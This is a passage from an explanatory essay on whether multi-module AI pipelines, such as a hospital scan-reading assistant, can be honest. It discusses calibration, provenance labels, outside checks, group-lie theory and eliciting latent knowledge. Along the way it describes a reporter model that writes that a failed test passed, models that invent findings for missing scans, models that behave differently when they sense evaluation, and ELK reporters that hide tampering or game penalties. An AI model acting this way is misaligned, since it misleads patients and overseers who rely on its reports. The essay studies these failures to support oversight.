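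A single average also hides differences between patients. If each module passes a probability with each result, the reporter can distinguish strong cases from weak ones. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the chance that all three results are right is about 94%. If the detector's figure drops to 0.60, the chance falls to 58%, and the reporter can trace the weakness to the scan. A recogniser can also pass on alternative results, such as "no fracture" at 0.6 and "new fracture" at 0.4.

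Each module's probabilities have to match how often the module is right. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence scores differed greatly between two speech recognisers and varied with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance. Engineers should check each module's scores against real outcomes before multiplying them.

A general warning about transcript errors is no substitute for word-by-word probabilities. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested a disclaimer in the prompt of three language models that answered questions from noisy transcripts. With the disclaimer, exact-match accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for one model and from 51.6% to 48.2% for another, and rose from 68.4% to 69.0% for the largest. This is unsurprising, because a disclaimer doesn't identify which words are wrong. The experiment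 didn't test word-by-word probabilities, so it is only indirect evidence for them.

The reporter must then put the number into words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does this by adjusting a confidence signal to match how often past answers were right, then choosing a hedging phrase that fits the adjusted figure. This made the wording a better guide to whether the answer was correct.

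### Labels that travel with a claim

A doctor can't tell from a probability where a claim came from. In the example of the invented metformin, the doctor needed to know that the drug appeared once, in a noisy stretch of the recording, and nowhere in the patient's records. A provenance label can carry this information if every part of the system passes it on with the claim.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether such labels keep claims from changing as agents pass them on. They passed claims from a fact-checking dataset through five agents in turn, using only claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence. In some runs, the agents passed on only text. In others, they also passed on whether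 the claim had support, its source, the evidence and a history of its transmission. The researchers used five open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with either the same model in all five positions or a different one in each, and repeated every run three times.

| After the fifth agent | Text only | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claim still has its original meaning, same model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
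| Claim still has its original meaning, five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Share of the output that is unsupported added detail, same model | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Share of the output that is unsupported added detail, five different models | 59.0% | 2.9% |

The differences are too large to dismiss, but it isn't clear that the information in the labels caused them. The labelled runs also used a structured format with a separate field for the claim, which may have encouraged the agents to copy it. With five different models, the first three agents didn't change the meaning of any claim, and measured drift was 0.000, as one would expect from copying. Copying one sentence is much easier than combining twenty into a medical note. An experiment that kept the format but left out the support status would help separate the two explanations.

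Models can also corrupt the labels when copying them. Mistral, fourth in the mixed sequence, returned a complete and correct label only 64.6% of the time. Ordinary software should therefore store and reattach the labels so that the agents never have to copy them.

Even a perfect label does not verify a claim, as Cao and Dou acknowledge. The claims that passed through all five agents unchanged were still unsupported at the end. If the speech recogniser outputs "I take Metformin" when nobody said it, an accurate label will identify the recogniser as the source. The clinician then knows where to check, but someone still has to listen to the recording.

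### Checks outside the model

A label doesn't help if the scan never arrives and the reporter fails to detect that it's missing. OpenAI's training to report missing inputs made invented descriptions much rarer but didn't eliminate them. Ordinary software can confirm that a file arrived and opened without relying on the model's honesty.

For the hospital's assistant, the software would count the images that reached the model, not the number on the upload form, and check that they weren't blank. If the user asked for a reading and no valid scan arrived, the software could block the answer or mark it with "No scan was received". Marking keeps any useful general advice, but a patient may overlook the warning and believe the invented fracture, so blocking is safer for a diagnosis.

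The same approach works for tool results. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a shared notebook for AI agents with a checklist that each entry must pass. One rule is that a numerical claim must be backed by real script output. An audit of two earlier experiments had shown why this was needed. The reported result for each was 20 of 20 questions answered, but only 14 answers in one and 12 in the other had evidence behind them. After a fix, both figures rose to 18. The audit illustrates the problem well, but it found the errors after the fact, so it doesn't test how many the checklist would catch.

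### Whether learned perception can be assured

Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices usually have to give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that nobody can do this for learned perception alone. Strong assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works and what could go wrong, but a trained network is too opaque for that, and testing covers only a small fraction of the inputs it might receive. The assurance therefore has to come from simpler parts around the network, which they call guards.

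A guard must not depend on the perception whose errors it is meant to catch. In a self-driving car, software can check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe, but if it relies on the car's perception system, it will miss any pedestrian that system missed. An emergency brake with its own radar avoids this problem, and engineers can assure it for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. In the hospital's assistant, the file check is like the radar brake because it works however badly the encoder performs. A second language model that reads only the reporter's description of the scan has the same weakness as the manoeuvre check, because it relies on that description being right.

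A guard can itself cause harm, as when an emergency brake fires unnecessarily and causes a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between the main system and the guard, which can use machine learning as long as it differs from the main system. If the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box that it can drive over, the middle layer might classify it as a possible hazard and change lanes before the brake has to act. For the hospital, this layer could be a second fracture detector that sends disagreements to a radiologist. If each detector missed 10% of fractures independently, both would miss only 1%. But both could miss the same faint fractures, and then the second detector would add little. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the benefit of such diversity is hard to estimate.

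The main objection to outside checks is that they cover only the failures someone foresaw. A check for missing files would pass a scan that belongs to another patient, and adding a check on patient names wouldn't help if that scan had been labelled with the right patient's name by mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this for general-purpose language models, since developers who don't know how people will use a model can't anticipate the hazards. Their case is stronger for a system with one purpose, because a hospital can list most of the ways a wrist scan might go missing.

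Training has a similar weakness, so the objection is not a reason to rely on the model instead. Ahmed and colleagues' model learned to decline black images but still described wrong ones. Using both training and checks seems best, because a well-trained model may notice a problem that nobody listed, and a check will catch a listed problem every time it runs correctly. Neither gives the kind of guarantee that Bloomfield and Rushby want for the perception itself.

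### Counting the costs

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. Contrastive decoding and Cheng and colleagues' method each roughly double the time per token, and OPERA, another decoding method in their comparison, multiplies it by seven. A few extra seconds hardly matter for a written report, but they might in a spoken conversation.

Unnecessary warnings and refusals are easier to overlook. Suppose one upload in 1,000 fails, and a check for blank images also flags 1% of valid scans. Staff will see about ten false alarms for every real failure, and may start to ignore the warnings. Refusals by the model can be worse, since the user also loses the answer. Ahmed and colleagues' most cautious model declined 22% of valid images.

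Training can also teach a reporter to hedge more often without giving it better evidence. Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Before training, it hedges on 10 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones. Afterwards, it hedges on 18 of the wrong answers and 60 of the right ones. A developer could report that the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose from 50% to 90%. But a doctor now has to recheck 78 answers instead of 15, and only 23% of the hedged answers are wrong, down from 67%. Hedging on 78 answers at random would have caught about 16 of the 20 errors. Testers should report how often the system hedges on both right and wrong answers.

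The table lists the repairs for each fault. The retests should include questions the system answered correctly before the repair, because any of these changes can introduce new errors.

| Fault | Repair | What it cannot fix | Test to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder lost a detail | Zoom or higher resolution, a better encoder, or joint training | Details that the software discards before the encoder runs | Probe the encoder on new patients, then recheck the reporter's stated confidence |
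| The prior overrode a detail | Greedy decoding, then contrastive decoding or changes to attention heads | Details that never reached the language model | Ask each question in opposite forms, and count real findings that the answers omit |
| A module passed on a bare label | Calibrated probabilities and alternative readings | Errors that the module makes with high confidence | Compare stated confidence with accuracy for the whole chain |
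| A claim lost its origin | Provenance labels that software stores and reattaches | False claims with accurate labels | Plant an unsupported claim and follow it to the final report |
| An input is missing | A check outside the model that blocks or marks the answer | Inputs that arrive intact but are wrong | Repeat the fault injection, with valid inputs to count false alarms |

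## Judging whether a whole pipeline can be honest

After the engineers finish their repairs, the hospital may want to tell patients that its assistant is honest. Testers can check the reporter's honesty by comparing what it wrote with what it judged, at least when they have its original trace. It isn't obvious what they should compare for the assistant as a whole. The same difficulty arises in Evans and colleagues' example of a company whose spokesperson believes something that other staff know is false. There are four main views on how to resolve it.

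Two cases show the differences. In the unused-fracture case, the encoder's output contains clear signs of a fracture, which a probe can read, but the language model doesn't use them. The reporter judges that the bone is intact and writes "no fracture". The deleted-error case involves the harness, the ordinary software that runs the reporter's tools and assembles its prompt. A programmer has set the harness to delete error messages. When the fracture detector crashes, the harness deletes the message, so the reporter's prompt contains no sign of trouble, and the reporter writes "All checks completed, no fracture found."

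### Honesty as a property of the reporter alone

The simplest view, which Xiao and colleagues adopt in their definition of an honesty bug, is that only the reporter can be honest or dishonest. The best argument for it is that honesty depends on whether a statement matches the speaker's judgment, and most parts of a pipeline make no judgments. An encoder turns pixels into vectors, and a retriever sorts passages by closeness. Neither can conclude that a bone is broken and then say otherwise, so an encoder that loses the signs of a fracture is not being dishonest.

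By this standard, the reporter is honest in both cases, because it writes what it judges to be so.

But a company can then make its system count as honest by keeping the reporter ignorant. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, describes a human version. At a press conference, someone asks a drug company's spokesperson whether its slow-release opioid is still safe if the coating is crushed. She doesn't know, guesses that the company thinks so, and says yes. The board believes the opposite, because confidential tests found that damaging the coating raises the risk of overdose and addiction. Hyska then adds an executive who deliberately kept the spokesperson uninformed so that nobody could say the company intended to deceive the public.

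The spokesperson is honest whether or not there is a scheming executive. A defender of the reporter-only view can accept this and blame the executive separately. But a patient who hears that the hospital's assistant is honest will probably assume this covers more than the last component of the pipeline.

### The pipeline as a group

People say that companies themselves lie, not just their spokespeople. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues for taking such talk literally. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and their explanations would be worse if they stopped. His principle is that if we can't explain how something behaves without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property.

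According to List, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. Firms and some AI systems can meet these conditions. This is the best argument for treating a pipeline as something that can be honest in its own right.

It covers the hospital's assistant only if the assistant's beliefs would explain something that the reporter's beliefs don't, and they probably wouldn't. If the assistant writes "no fracture", we can explain this by what the encoder passed on and what the reporter concluded. A team of twenty agents that divide up the work, vote and keep a shared record is a better candidate, because the team may pursue a plan that no single agent has worked out. List also allows that some simpler AI systems are better viewed as advanced tools than as agents.

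If a pipeline does qualify, we need to know what it believes. On one theory, a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as the group's view. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose book *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) deals with group lies at length, objects to this theory with the example of a tobacco company. Every board member knows that smoking causes cancer, but the board votes to accept that it is safe. If the vote fixes what the company believes, then the company isn't lying when it tells the public that smoking is safe. (Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, replies that Lackey's argument isn't decisive.)

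A team of agents with a shared notebook has the same weakness. If the team believes whatever the notebook records, software that deletes errors from the notebook also changes the team's belief to match what the team reports.

Hormio (2022) quotes Lackey's definitions in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*. A group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their reasons, when combined, aren't seriously incoherent. Operative members are those with the authority to decide on the matter. A group lies if it states something to someone, believes it to be false, and intends to be deceptive about it.

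In most pipelines, the reporter is the only part that could count as a member with beliefs. On Lackey's account, the pipeline then believes whatever the reporter believes, so the verdicts are the same as on the reporter-only view. The two views can differ when a pipeline has several language models. If four of five agents judged that a test had failed and the fifth tells the user that it passed, Lackey's account lets us say that the team stated something it believed to be false, even if the fifth agent was sincere.

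Hyska's scheming executive is the hardest case for Lackey's account. The company believes that the crushed pill is unsafe and states that it is safe, but it lies only if it also intends to deceive. If a group's intention is built out of its members' intentions, the company has no such intention, because the board doesn't know about the statement until later. The company might have one if intention depends instead on how the whole group functions. But Lackey treats assertion differently from belief on the principle that you can authorise someone to speak for you but not to believe for you. Nobody can intend for you either, so on the same principle a group's intention should depend on its members.

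*Group Assertions and Group Lies* responds to problems with Lackey's account by dropping the requirement that the group intend to deceive and broadening the requirement that it believe the opposite of what it says. Under this definition, the drug company could count as a liar because its board knew the truth. The definition helps less with a harness that deletes errors, because the language models in the pipeline may never have learned about the crash.

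### The pipeline as an instrument

If it is this hard to identify what holds beliefs in a pipeline, we might do better to judge the pipeline by how often its reports are true and under what conditions. We already judge thermometers this way, without asking whether they are honest. A nurse trusts a thermometer because it has been right before and because someone has calibrated it for the temperatures that patients have. The main advantage of this approach is that testers can measure a pipeline's reliability without access to a trace or a theory of group belief. Evans and colleagues favour truthfulness as a public standard for similar reasons.

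We expect a person's word to be accurate, as we expect a thermometer's reading to be, but we also expect the person to tell us when they don't know, and we can hold it against them if they make something up. An overall reliability score can hide whether a system's false reports are mistakes or inventions. Suppose two assistants each give 10 false reports in 100. One misses faint fractures, while the other reads scans perfectly but invents a finding whenever an upload fails, which happens one time in ten. At a clinic where three uploads in ten fail, the second assistant would give 30 false reports in 100.

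A supporter of the instrument view can answer that the testers should have measured reliability separately for failed uploads. The supporter could also count "I examined the scan" as a separate claim, which is false when there was no scan. These are good answers for conditions the testers thought of.

The instrument view doesn't deal with systems that behave differently when tested. A thermometer's errors don't depend on whether anyone is checking it, so its record is a good guide to its future readings. But some language models mention in their reasoning that they may be under evaluation, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. For such a model, a good test record supports trust in ordinary use only if the model would report the same way when it saw no sign of a test. To find out, testers have to ask whether the model says what it judges to be true, which is the honesty question the instrument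 view was meant to avoid.

Under the instrument view, a deliberate deletion in the harness also counts the same as an accidental one, because the user gets the same false report. That is reasonable for a patient deciding whether to rely on the report, but a hospital deciding whether to buy from the same supplier again most needs to know whether the deletion was deliberate.

### The builder as the honest or dishonest party

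In the deleted-error case, a person decided what the reporter would receive. It seems natural to say that this person, or the company, was dishonest and used the assistant to mislead. According to *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, when someone speaks for a group, the group is the principal, meaning it is responsible for what the spokesperson asserts on its behalf. If the hospital authorises an assistant to answer patients, the hospital is arguably the principal too.

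This view also covers designs that mislead without a false sentence. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, the board of a company called Nicotella learns that its new e-cigarette can explode. The board hides the evidence and tells the marketing staff to make claims only about the smoke, which is safe. The advertisements are true but meant to make people think the product is safe. A builder could do the same by instructing the reporter to mention only the checks that finished. "The bone alignment check found no problems" would be true, but the patient would not learn that the fracture detector had crashed.

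But if only builders can be dishonest, the standard misses cases in which the model is at fault. Suppose the reporter receives the detector's error message, notes in its trace that the check failed, and tells the patient that all checks completed. The builder was honest, having trained the reporter not to do this, tested it carefully and published the results, but the reporter still told the patient something it judged to be false.

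Who should pay for the harm is also a separate question, because a contract that settles liability doesn't make the assistant's statement honest. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, and that liability agreements can plausibly fill the gap only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

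| View | Encoder holds a fracture signal that the reporter never uses | Harness deletes an error message |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reporter can be honest | Honest mistake | Honest mistake |
| The pipeline is a group, on Lackey's definitions | No lie, because no member believes there is a fracture | No lie, because no member believes a check failed |
| The pipeline is an instrument | A false report, which lowers its reliability | A false report, whether or not the deletion was deliberate |
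| The builder is the honest or dishonest party | Not dishonest, unless the builder knew of the weakness and hid it | Dishonest, if the builder knew what the deletion would hide |

The reporter-only view and the builder view are compatible because they judge different parties, but together they still don't cover every case. If a bug makes the harness delete errors, the reporter and the builder are both honest, even though one part of the system had information that contradicted the report. To decide whether that matters, we need to know when information inside a system counts as something the system knows.

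### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to get a network to report what it has worked out internally. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, which it observes through cameras and other sensors. A network called the predictor takes the camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the actions if the diamond looks safe.

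Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still seem to show the diamond in place. But the predictor can predict that video correctly only if its internal state represents the swap or the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train an extra output, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from that internal state.

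The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still shows it, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

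Training may not favour the translator, which reports what the model detects, over the simulator, which predicts what a person would say. People can label only the cases they understand, and on those cases the two give the same answers. If people make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes. Suppose radiologists label 1,000 wrist scans and miss 20 hairline fractures that the model's encoder detects. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 980, and training penalises it for correctly reporting the 20 fractures.

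The hospital could correct those 20 labels with later scans, once the healing bone is visible. Christiano and colleagues agree that better labels help, but they want a method that works even when nobody can get them. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. This would expose a reporter that imitates the observers, but not one that reasons as well as any human could. That reporter would still fail once the AI tampered in a way no human understands.

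Another idea is to look for odd patterns in the answers. Suppose a harmless-looking action leads to tampering 49% of the time and to a successful defence 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all runs. A translator reports those rates. A simulated human doesn't know that the action leads to tampering, and thinks the two explanations are equally likely whenever the diamond looks safe. The simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of runs and a successful defence in about 25%, but almost never reports both in the same run, whereas unrelated events would occur together in about 6% of runs. Trainers could penalise this lack of overlap, but a simulator could learn to adjust its answers until the pattern looked normal.

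The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar failure. Trainers might reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, but a simulator could vary its answers by using that state as a source of random numbers, without translating it.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find a counterexample, but these counterexamples show only that a method could fail, not that it would fail on an ordinary model today. The more immediate concern for the hospital is that an assistant trained to read scans with only radiologists' reports as labels may learn to say what a radiologist would say, even where its encoder contains better information.

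### When a fact in one module counts as the system's knowledge

Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list signs that would make it hard to deny that a model knew its answer was wrong. Three of them are especially useful for a pipeline:

- The model understands the question. It answers correctly when people can check the answer, and it can follow how people talk about the subject.
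- Something in the model's computation reliably goes with the fact, and this link helps the model do its task.
- The link helps on this particular input, and not just on average.

The encoder in the unused-fracture case fails the first test because it doesn't handle questions. It may also fail the second, because its fracture signal could be a by-product of learning to match pictures with captions and might never have helped with any task. The language model understands the word "fracture", which the encoder doesn't, but it hasn't picked up that there is one in this scan.

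That isn't enough for the system to know about the fracture. Suppose a letter in Polish arrives at an office where one employee reads Polish, but a colleague files the letter before she sees it. The office has the letter and someone who could read it, but it doesn't know what is in the letter. It would have known if she had read it.

It is reasonable, then, to require that the reporter have a working way to get the fact. A fact in one module counts as the system's knowledge if the module encodes it reliably and the reporter takes it into account. The fact is available, but not yet known, if the reporter could get it by ordinary means, such as requesting a closer look or calling a tool it already has. In Ding and colleagues' counting test, for example, the model sometimes answered wrongly but drew the right number of boxes when asked, so the right count was available.

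If only a tester's trained probe can extract the fracture, the fact is neither known nor available, because the assistant has no such probe.

Available facts matter because a careful speaker would have checked them. Lackey's account of when a group's belief is justified includes a similar idea. *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence*, by Brown, says that justification on this account depends on the evidence that members "do and should have had". *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains why. If a tobacco company could choose which evidence to accept, it could ignore the studies linking smoking to cancer, keep a few small studies that found no harm, and end up with a justified belief that smoking is safe. A builder whose harness deletes errors has the same power over what the reporter can justifiably believe.

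### Sincere votes that add up to a contradiction

Certifying each part of a pipeline as honest does not establish that the whole pipeline is honest, even when every part makes sincere judgments. List and Pettit (2004) explain why in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. In their example, three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable, which requires both. A majority can accept that the contract was valid, and a majority can accept that the defendant broke it, while a majority rejects liability because only one judge accepts both. The same pattern can arise when three models judge whether an X-ray is the patient's and whether it shows a fracture.

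| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model's row is consistent, but the majority row isn't. Software that writes its report from the majority votes would state that the scan is the patient's, that it shows a fracture, and that the two are not both true. At least one of these three statements is false, although every model voted sincerely.

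This is known as the discursive dilemma, and a different voting rule won't remove it without some sacrifice. List and Pettit cite their earlier proof that no procedure can meet all of these conditions and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes everything that follows from it:

- It accepts any combination of votes, as long as each voter is consistent.
- It gives every voter equal weight.
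- It decides each proposition only from the votes on that proposition, and uses the same rule for all of them.

A developer can drop the last condition by taking votes on p and q and deriving "p and q" from the results. The report then says that the patient's scan shows a fracture, even though two of the three models reject that claim. A vote only on "p and q" gives the opposite report. Both reports are consistent, but the developer's choice of rule, not any model's judgment, determines which one the patient reads.

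The theorem applies to yes/no judgments, so it helps if the models pass on probabilities instead. If each model is certain of its votes, the averages are 67% for p, 67% for q and 33% for both together. These figures are consistent, because two things that are each 67% likely can both be true only a third of the time. But the contradiction returns if the software turns every figure above 50% into a "yes" and every figure below it into a "no".

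Even a unanimous vote can rest on conflicting reasons. The Philosophers' Magazine describes 99 prison guards who all believe someone is planning an escape. A third think it is only Alan, a third only Bart and a third only Chris. For each prisoner, 66 guards believe he isn't planning one. If three fracture detectors all report a break, but each in a different bone, a report that "all three detectors found a fracture" is true but makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. Lackey's requirement that the members' reasons fit together is meant to exclude such cases.

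The problem also arises outside voting. Hu and colleagues point out that properties verified for each component may not hold when the components interact. They describe an agent whose add-on skills each pass a safety review but break regulations when the agent combines them.

### A false module and a checker

The reverse can also happen, because a pipeline can give true reports even though one of its parts is often wrong. Suppose a summarising model gets 100 of 1,000 test results wrong. A checker compares every summary with the log. It blocks 90 of the wrong summaries, along with 45 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 865 summaries that get through, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2%, compared with 10% before. (The earlier chain of three modules had no such checker.)

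The result is the same if the summariser is lying rather than mistaken, because the checker still prevents most of its false statements from reaching the user. So honest parts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for an honest report.

For practical use, Christiano and colleagues similarly recommend training several different reporters and treating an action as suspect if any one of them reports tampering. They think a faulty reporter will usually err by saying what a person would expect, so an alarming answer deserves attention even if the other reporters disagree. This method stops working if training rewards the reporters for being alarming or for differing from one another. It also increases false alarms. If three independent checkers each flag 5% of good reports, together they flag about 14%.

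### A definition of pipeline honesty

Hormio proposes two conditions for honest statements by organised groups that claim expertise. A statement shouldn't conflict with what the group knows, or with the beliefs of the subgroups responsible for the matter, unless there is a coherent reason for the change. The group must also have gathered its evidence and formed its position in good faith.

Hormio's example is the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said in 2019 that climate change wasn't a top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had been writing otherwise for years. She points out that spokespeople in such cases may sincerely believe what they say, but that their statement is still a lie by the group.

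These conditions are easier to adapt to a pipeline than Lackey's definition of a lie, because testers can check for conflicts and look at how the evidence was gathered without first finding a shared intention. With the reporter's own judgment added, they suggest a definition that testers could use. A pipeline's report is honest if every claim that it states or clearly implies meets three conditions:

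1. **Judgment.** The reporter judges the claim to be true when it makes it, and sounds about as sure as it is.
2. **Availability.** The claim doesn't conflict with anything that another part passed on, or would have passed on in response to an ordinary request. If it does, the report mentions the conflict, or the system had a good reason to dismiss it.
3. **Design.** Nobody who builds or runs the system has set it up to keep unwelcome results from the reporter or the user, or knowingly left such a set-up in place, without telling the user.

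A report that fails only the availability condition resembles a careless statement by an organisation whose departments don't share information. Calling it a lie would be wrong and unfair, so testers should publish the result for each condition, not just a single verdict.

| Case | Judgment | Availability | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder holds a fracture signal that only a trained probe can read | Met | Met | Met |
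| The same, but the model finds the fracture when asked to outline it | Met | Not met | Met |
| The harness deletes an error message because of a bug | Met | Not met | Met, until someone learns of the bug and leaves it |
| The harness deletes error messages on purpose | Met | Not met | Not met |
| The reporter notes that a test failed and writes that it passed | Not met | Not met | Met |
| An upload fails, the server logs the failure, and the reporter invents a fracture | Unclear without a trace | Not met | Met |

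The original trace is the evidence for the judgment condition. To check availability, testers need logs of what each part produced, and they need to rerun the system with a more specific request. A simple count can provide much of the evidence for the design condition, even if testers don't know what the builder intended. Suppose the hospital's tools return 1,000 normal results and 50 errors in a week, and 990 of the normal results but only 2 of the errors reach the reporter. The harness is then passing on 99% of normal results but only 4% of errors.

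There may be an innocent explanation. For example, the harness may cut long messages to save space, and error messages are often long. But if the builder has seen these figures and leaves the harness unchanged without telling users, the design condition is not met.

### Cases that the definition handles badly

The phrase "an ordinary request" is vague. An assistant with a search engine could find evidence against many of its claims if it searched for long enough, but no one would expect it to do that before every sentence. A hospital could list the sources that the assistant must check for a wrist scan, but nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose assistant, and testers will disagree about how much checking was enough.

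Some filters keep information from the reporter for good reasons. A harness might withhold a patient's psychiatric records from an assistant that answers questions about wrists. The design condition may not apply here, because it concerns unwelcome results. But the records might include a drug that weakens bones, which would be relevant to the assistant's answer. Telling the user that the system withheld something could then reveal what the filter was meant to protect, especially if the user is a relative of the patient.

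The definition also assumes that one reporter judges each claim. If software writes the report from the votes of several models, there may be no such judgment, as with the conclusion that two of the three models rejected. Testers could require a final model to read the votes and endorse the report, but that would change the system they are testing.

Divided ownership causes a different problem. One supplier's tool might print its errors at the end of a long output, while another supplier's harness keeps only the first 2,000 characters. Together they remove nearly every error message without either company knowing. The report then fails the availability condition, although nobody fails the design condition. The word "knowingly" also gives the companies a reason not to find out. Hu and colleagues' standard for responsibility, which asks what a party should have known, would remove that incentive,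 but it would also start arguments about how much testing each supplier owed the other.

The hardest system to judge is one that never collects unfavourable evidence. A builder who wants favourable reports can leave out the fracture detector, so that there are no detector errors to delete, or choose an encoder that misses hairline fractures. With such an encoder, no part of the system would hold anything that contradicts "no fracture". The reporter would be sincere, the logs would show no deletions, and all three conditions would appear to be met. Either choice fails the design condition if the builder made it to avoid unwelcome findings, but an outsider couldn't distinguish it from a choice made to save money.
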